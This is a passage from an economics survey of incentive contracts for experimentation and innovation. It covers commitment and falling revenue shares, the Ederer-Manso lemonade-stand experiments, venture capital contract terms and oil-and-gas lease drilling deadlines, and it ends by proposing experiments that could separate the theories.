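The seven-period row of the first table shows how the cost builds up. Period 7 is the last, so the one-period share of 48.1% is enough. In period 6 the one-period share is 40.5%, but the founder can wait for period 7, so the principal has to offer 49.2%. In period 5 she has to offer 49.5% instead of 34.4%. In period 1 she pays 46.9% for an attempt that would have cost her 20.0% if the project ended then. Most of what she pays for an early success compensates for future payments she may never make.

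The principal therefore has a reason to make the founder's future worse. One way is to delay funding the next attempt, as Hörner and Samuelson explain in a 2012 version of their paper. A founder in period 4 with one more attempt to come needs a share of 35.7% now if that attempt comes in the next period. If the principal delays it by one period, he needs 35.1%, because the later money is worth less to him today.

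But the investor has to be willing to wait when the time comes. If her choices depend only on the current belief, she could make any profit from funding the founder next month by funding the founder this month instead. So she will wait only if she expects no profit from funding in either month, and an investor who relies on this kind of delay earns nothing while it lasts.

Hörner and Samuelson find that the efficient equilibria follow a different pattern, which depends on the history of the relationship as well as on the belief. The founder experiments as much as possible over an initial period, and then the two switch to the worst equilibrium still available. Doing the work early doesn't by itself mean a larger share for early success. The early attempts are the most valuable because the belief is highest, and the bleak prospect after them makes them cheaper. In the table, an investor who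 moved from the seven-period row to the four-period row would gain for the same reason, although the worst continuation need not be a complete stop. The 2009 version of their paper describes relationships that either wind down or end inefficiently early.

The switch to the bad phase doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, because that phase is itself an equilibrium. Once both sides expect it, neither can gain by departing from it alone.

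The investor and the founder might still both gain by departing from the plan together. Bergemann and Hege raised this objection to the threat to fund slowly, and it applies to any arrangement that relies on a bad phase after a good one. Hörner and Samuelson find that equilibria of this kind make the investor better off than those that depend only on the belief, and may make the founder better off too. But they compare whole relationships, judged from the start. On the day of the switch, the two may well prefer to carry on as before. Whether they can hold to the plan depends on how easily they can talk each other out of it. An investor who backs many founders may gain more from a reputation for stopping than from one extra attempt.

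### Commitment and the slope of the share

The principal's ability to keep her promises mainly affects how long the funding lasts and how fast it comes when the founder only chooses whether to invest the money. When he searches among many approaches, it also affects whether his share falls.

Wu's Proposition 6 assumes that everyone knows how hard the problem is. At each moment, the investor sets the founder's share for that moment only. The founder sees it and decides how fast to open new approaches, and they repeat this until he succeeds. Wu proves that there is an equilibrium in which the investor always offers the same share and the founder always puts the same effort into each approach. They learn nothing about the problem from failure, so the investor has no reason to change her offer.

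An investor who can commit gives the same founder a revenue share that falls over time, so the fall comes from commitment. She keeps the incentive for period 10 weak because a stronger one would raise his pay for earlier successes. If period 10 arrives without a success, that reason no longer applies, and she would like to raise his share above the level set in the contract.

If the founder expects the raise, he has less reason to hurry in the early periods. This removes the time pressure that made the falling share worthwhile. As with the promise to stop, a court would not prevent the raise, because both sides would welcome it.

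Wu explains why commitment has value here by citing a 1990 paper by Drew Fudenberg and coauthors on when a series of short contracts can do as well as a long one. One of its conditions is that both sides know what will be technically possible later. Wu's investor doesn't know this, because the chance of success next year depends on how many approaches the founder has already opened, and only the founder knows that number.

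Proposition 6 shows that an equilibrium with a constant share exists, but it doesn't rule out others. The strategies in this equilibrium depend only on the current state of the search, and Hörner and Samuelson's results suggest that the two parties might do better if their strategies also depended on their history. The proposition also leaves out learning about difficulty. Such learning changes the share the founder needs, so there is no reason to expect a constant share when it occurs, with or without commitment.

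In the examples, a promise to stop is worth far more to the investor than a promise to lower the share over time. Wu's investor gains only about 0.2% from a falling share compared with the best constant one. The investor who can't promise to stop after four periods loses 30% of her profit.

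## What experiments and real contracts show

To test these theories directly, researchers need to know what the contract promised for success at each date and what the agent did while the principal was not watching. They can record both in a laboratory experiment. Outside the laboratory, they can sometimes obtain the contract, but they usually have to infer the agent's choices from his results.

### The lemonade stand

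Manso advised paying little for early success and more for late success when the agent can fall back on a known method. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this advice on participants at Harvard Business School's laboratory, who ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose the location, price, color, and amounts of sugar and lemon.

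In a letter, the previous manager described a product that sold well in the business district and said he had never tried another location. The school was the best location, but only for a very different product, one that was sweeter, less sour, cheaper, and pink instead of green. Participants who moved to the school but kept the old recipe earned less than before, so exploration tended to fail at first.

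| Pay | Participants | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | At the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profit in all 20 periods | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profit in the last 10 periods only | 47 | 82% | Over 80% |
| The same, with dismissal after period 10 if profits are low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with dismissal and a payment to those dismissed | 78 | 59% | 65% |

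Participants who shared in the profit throughout mostly refined the old recipe. Those who earned nothing from the first ten periods found the school about twice as often. They also made more for the business, averaging 111 francs (the experiment's currency) per period against 96 under the constant share and 102 under the wage, although they were paid the least of the three groups.

Even during ten unpaid periods, participants spent more time on each decision than those on a fixed wage, presumably because what they learned would raise their pay later.

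The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit. A participant could reach the required profit by staying in the business district, so exploring put his job at risk for no immediate gain. Paying those who were dismissed restored some exploration. The payment's effect on the final location is less certain than it appears in the table, because the last column leaves out the 13 and 21 people dismissed in the two groups. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location at the end of period 10, the difference between the two dismissal groups was no longer statistically significant.

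A contract might also work as a hint, since someone who learns that his first ten periods do not count may conclude that he is supposed to explore. To check this, the experimenters showed another 70 people both profit-sharing contracts and assigned each person one of them by rolling a die. Of those assigned the late share, 69% finished at the school, compared with 39% of those assigned the constant share.

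### When an unpaid start backfires

A second experiment, with 30 participants, followed Manso's two-period model more closely. In each period, a participant could stay at home, prospect for gold on a known mountain, or try a new one. The known mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time. The new mountain either always yielded 100 nuggets or always yielded nothing, and in one version it had a 35% chance of always yielding 100.

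In that version, trying the new mountain first yields 102.5 nuggets on average over the two periods, and using the known one twice yields 100. Exploring also costs the participant 0.675 more. With a 10% share in both periods, exploring earns him only 0.25 more, which is less than the extra cost, so he should not explore. If the 10% share applies only to the second period, exploring earns him 1.75 more, because it raises that period's average yield from 50 to 67.5. Under the constant share, 9 of the 30 participants tried the new mountain first, and under the late share 24 did.

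A larger constant share would also have worked here, though not in Manso's own example. At 27%, the extra 2.5 nuggets cover the extra cost. But a principal who paid 27% throughout would keep about 75 nuggets on average, compared with about 96 under the late 10% share if the agent responded as the theory predicts.

The late share did worse than the constant share when the new mountain had only a 5% chance of being good. Exploring was then rarely worthwhile, and 17 of the 30 participants under the late share stayed at home in the unpaid period, while nobody did under the constant share. Ederer and Manso calculate that the principal would have earned 59 nuggets under the late share and 76 under the constant one.

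Both experiments support Manso's model, but they are only weak evidence about models in which success ends the work. A participant who discovers the school in period 4 can sell there for 16 more periods, so a late share rewards his early discovery. A founder with only one prize to win cannot benefit in this way. The lemonade experiment had no group that received a share of profit only in the first ten periods, so it compares late pay with constant pay but not with early pay.

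*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the lemonade experiment. It covers all five treatments in Shanghai, with at least 379 participants, and the first three in Massachusetts, with at least 144. In March 2026 the registry still listed the study as ongoing.

### Long grants and short ones

Scientists on grants receive no share of any revenue, but the timing of the funder's review matters to them. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two American funders of the life sciences. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, reviews its grants sooner, expects results the scientist specified in advance, and is less forgiving at renewal.

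According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), an account of the working paper, the Hughes group had only 73 scientists, whom the institute began to support between 1993 and 1995 and the study followed through 2006.

The institute chooses scientists who are already unusually successful, so they might have outperformed their peers on any grant. Azoulay and his coauthors therefore tracked how their output changed over time and compared it with that of similarly accomplished, publicly funded scientists, giving more weight to those whose records made them likely candidates for a Hughes appointment. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved further into new topics.

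This weighting can correct only for what appears in a scientist's record. If the institute's reviewers recognized promise that publications and prizes did not yet show, part of the difference is due to their judgment rather than the grant. Ederer and Manso raise the same problem for field studies generally, including several that link heavily cited patents to long-term pay for heads of research or to longer waits before managers can exercise stock options. The Hughes appointment also combines a longer horizon with more freedom, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

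### What founders' contracts depend on

Venture capital contracts come closer to the models, because the founder holds a share of the company. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examines the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital firms. Most date from 1996 to early 1999. The firms volunteered the documents and were probably better than average, but this matters little for a study of what contracts contain.

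Founders' stakes depended on both performance and time:

| Founders' average stake if they | All rounds | First rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and meet every milestone | 31.1% | 39.5% |
| Stay but miss the milestones | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Miss the milestones and leave before any shares vest | 24.3% | 29.6% |

In first rounds, missing the milestones reduced the founders' stake by 1.8 percentage points, and leaving reduced it by another 8.1. The second reduction comes from vesting, which lets the company take back some of a founder's shares, or buy them cheaply, if he leaves early, though he has fewer shares to lose the longer he stays.

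Vesting resembles a rising share, but it rewards staying with the company rather than succeeding late. A founder who builds a working product in his first year keeps vesting as long as he stays, so he gains nothing by holding the product back until his fourth. Kaplan and Strömberg see vesting partly as protection against a founder who threatens to leave, and partly as a way for the board to judge him, since it can dismiss him before his shares vest.

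Companies without revenue relied most heavily on vesting. Contracts in volatile and research-intensive industries also tended to use vesting instead of explicit milestones, perhaps because the available performance measures were poor indicators of the founder's work. This poses a problem for the theory of timed shares, which requires a success that both sides can verify. Such a success may be hardest to specify in a contract for the most exploratory companies.

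Some contracts did favor early success explicitly. In one, the investors received fewer shares if the company secured a distribution agreement within three months. In another, the later the company listed on the stock market, the more investors could claim afterward. About 55% of the conditions in these contracts, excluding vesting, had a time limit, typically 12 to 18 months.

Dividends that accumulate on the investors' preferred stock have a similar effect but are less visible. In 44% of rounds, the stock earned a dividend, typically 8% a year, that the company did not have to pay out but that increased what it owed the investors before ordinary shareholders received anything. Suppose an investor puts in $4.5 million and holds participating preferred stock, which first repays her claim and then gives her a part of whatever is left. The founder has 30% of the ordinary shares, and the company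 is sold for $20 million. With an 8% dividend that does not compound, the founder gets 22.7% of the price if the sale takes place after one year and 20.6% after five.

The founder knows about this falling share when he signs. But an investor who wanted interest on her money would ask for the same term even if she was not worried about delay. The term also tends not to apply in the largest successes, because nearly all the contracts converted the preferred stock into ordinary shares if the company went public at a high enough price.

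### Why dilution is not a promised falling share

Bergemann and Hege offered different evidence, which is that founders' stakes fall over successive financing rounds. Assuming the founders met all their conditions, their average stake was 39.5% after the first round, 25.7% after the second, 23.6% after the third, and 21.5% after later ones. Where Kaplan and Strömberg had contracts for two consecutive rounds of the same company, the founders' stake fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points between them.

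A founder's stake can fall by that much without losing value. Suppose he owns 40% of a company worth $15 million, and a new investor adds $5 million for a quarter of the enlarged company. The founder's stake drops to 30%, but 30% of $20 million is still $6 million. He has sold part of his claim for cash that the company can use. In Bergemann and Hege's contract, by contrast, the prize is the same size at every date, and a late success gives him less of it.

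The five-period project shows how far dilution alone can lower a founder's share. Suppose that the founder is certain to work honestly, so that he needs no incentive at all. At the start of each period, he raises 0.02 by selling new shares to investors who expect to break even. Without discounting, his share falls as follows:

| Period | Founder's share after selling new shares | Smallest share that keeps a tempted founder honest |
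|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 42.4% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 40.4% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 58.9% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 34.4% |

The first column falls by more than half even though the founder faces no temptation. It falls faster with each failure because the company is worth less, so he has to sell a larger part of it to raise the same 0.02. The second column comes from Bergemann and Hege's formula.

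Dilution does penalize delay, because a founder who needs another round has to give up more shares. In this example, the penalty is large enough to deter even a founder who is tempted to divert funds. Falling stakes are therefore consistent with Bergemann and Hege's model, but they would look much the same if nobody could divert funds. The price of new funding determines how fast stakes fall, and Kaplan and Strömberg define a new round as one whose price and terms the parties did not set in advance. They interpret the decline mainly as payment for further funding. They also suggest that the founder needs weaker incentives in later rounds because investors know him better, and that a growing company has to give shares to the managers it hires.

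A single round is a better place to look for a promised path. In 34 of the 98 first rounds, investors paid about half of the committed money at the start and made the rest depend on later events. The parties fixed the terms of those later payments at signing, so a founder could work out what share he would own if he succeeded before or after each one. Comparing those shares, with total funding held constant, would test the falling share much more directly than comparing rounds.

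Even promises within a round were not always firm. In about 30% of later rounds, the parties changed some term of an earlier contract, and in five cases they waived a condition for releasing money. In the previous section, this kind of leniency made the investor's promise to stop funding hard to believe.

### Drilling deadlines

An oil and gas lease includes a literal revenue share. The landowner is the principal and the drilling company is the agent. The company pays for the wells, and it pays the landowner a fee at signing and a fixed percentage of the revenue, called a royalty. She does not rely on the fee alone because the company knows more than she does about how productive its wells will be. A royalty lets her collect more from the companies whose wells turn out to be most productive, which reduces their information rent.

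Leases also carry a deadline. The company loses the lease if it has not drilled by then, but a single producing well usually keeps the lease in force for as long as gas flows. The company's share is therefore constant up to the deadline and zero afterwards. Wu's theorem on falling shares does not cover a drop this sudden. The landowner has a good reason to enforce the deadline, since she can lease the land again for a new fee, whereas the investor in a failing project has nobody else to sell it to.

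Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024), in *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, studied the Haynesville Shale, a gas field in Louisiana. About two thirds of the leases with a recorded royalty left the company 75% of the revenue, and 92% of leases had a three-year drilling deadline, most of them with an option to buy two more years. The field is divided into units of about a square mile, and companies had drilled in 712 of the 1,226 units in the sample.

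First wells clustered just before the first lease in a unit was due to expire. A second cluster came two years later and was larger where that lease had an extension option. Many of these wells seem to have served mainly to hold the land. By March 2017, 74% of the drilled units still had only one well. In a smaller sample of 73 first wells, those drilled when no lease in the unit was about to expire earned an estimated $1.18 million on average. Those drilled when leases on more than a tenth of the unit's land were about to expire earned $0.24 million, and 37% of them lost money.

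The clusters show that a deadline moves drilling, but not what companies would have done without one. Herrnstadt and colleagues therefore estimated a model of when companies drill and how much water they use to fracture the rock, and simulated four kinds of lease:

| Company's share and deadline | First well within 5 years | Water per well (million gallons) | Total value to both sides ($ million) |
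|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, none | 40.1% | 7.4 | 5.63 |
| 75%, none | 22.4% | 5.4 | 4.66 |
| 100%, five years | 60.7% | 7.4 | 5.49 |
| 75%, five years | 42.2% | 5.3 | 4.73 |

A company that keeps 75% of the revenue but pays all the costs waits for a higher gas price before it drills. The deadline offsets this delay and brings the chance of a well within five years almost back to what it would be without a royalty. Without a royalty, a deadline makes companies drill too soon.

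The royalty reduces the company's share, so the company makes fewer costly attempts, as Wu's founder does when his share is smaller. Unlike the founder, whose effort on an open approach is free, the company also puts less into each attempt, because water and the other materials for fracturing cost money. The deadline doesn't increase what the company puts into each attempt, speeds up only the first well, and crowds drilling into the last months, so it recovers only 7.3% of the value that the royalty destroys. In a simulation of older kinds of gas field, where a lease has room for one well and no fracturing is involved, the deadline recovers 42.6%.

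The benefit of deadlines to landowners is less clear. In an earlier version of the study, *The Economics of Time-Limited Development Options*, Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2020) concluded that a deadline can raise both the owner's revenue and total value. In the 2024 version, the effect on the owner's revenue is small, and slightly negative in the main simulation, mainly because a company facing a deadline pays less for the lease. If the later result is right, the model does not explain why nearly every lease has a deadline.

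In the same simulations, the owner earns the most with a 25% royalty, which is also the most common royalty in the data. The owner's best royalty would be 39% if companies could not economize on fracturing. A principal can therefore overestimate the share she should keep if she considers only whether the agent will make an attempt and not how well he will do it.

The drilling clusters were observed, but the effects of the royalty come from the model, because the leases varied too little for those effects to be measured directly. In the model, companies wait for a better price. They know how good their land is, apart from luck in each well, so their beliefs about it don't fall with each failure.

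Drilling in untested areas is closer to exploration. In *Determinants of the Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter tracked drilling in each year of Gulf of Mexico leases sold between 1954 and 1990. They found that models of companies acting independently described the timing of drilling better than models of companies cooperating. A company can learn from a neighbor's well without paying for it, so it has a reason to wait that does not depend on its share. In the Haynesville, drilling clustered before the deadline whether or not a company controlled the surrounding units, so waiting for neighbors does not seem to explain the pattern there.

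### Data that would separate the theories

None of these studies observes an agent working toward a single prize under a schedule that sets his reward for success at each date. The lemonade stand keeps selling after a discovery, so success does not bring a single prize. The venture capital contracts show what founders were promised but not how they spent their time or the investors' money. The leases have a timed reward, but the companies that hold them do not grow more pessimistic about a project as their attempts fail.

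Researchers could run the founder's project unchanged as a laboratory experiment. Participants would have five periods, a project with a 50% chance of being good, and a constant 35% share of the prize. In each period they would receive 0.02, which they could spend on an attempt or keep. Half of them would stop receiving these payments once they succeeded, while the other half would receive all five regardless of success.

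If participants are patient and care only about their average earnings, the second group should make an attempt in every period until it succeeds. The first group should keep the money for two periods and start work in the third. The two groups would face the same beliefs, costs and share, so any difference in delay would come from the income that success cuts off. That lost income also distinguishes the falling share in Bergemann and Hege from the rising share in Halac and colleagues. Giving the experiment a 10% chance of ending after each period would make later rewards worth less, and would test whether a gently rising share then keeps the second group at work.

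Testing Wu's theory requires a different measurement, because letting the share fall changes the investor's profit too little for a realistic experiment to detect. After a long search, it has a much larger effect on how many approaches the founder has opened. An experimenter would therefore have to charge participants for each new approach and record when they opened each one.

Outside the laboratory, research grants might offer a similar comparison. Some funders take back unspent money when a project finishes early, and others let the recipient keep it for further work. If agents delay because finishing early would lose them income, projects under the first rule should finish later than comparable projects under the second, and the difference should be largest when much of the grant remains unspent.
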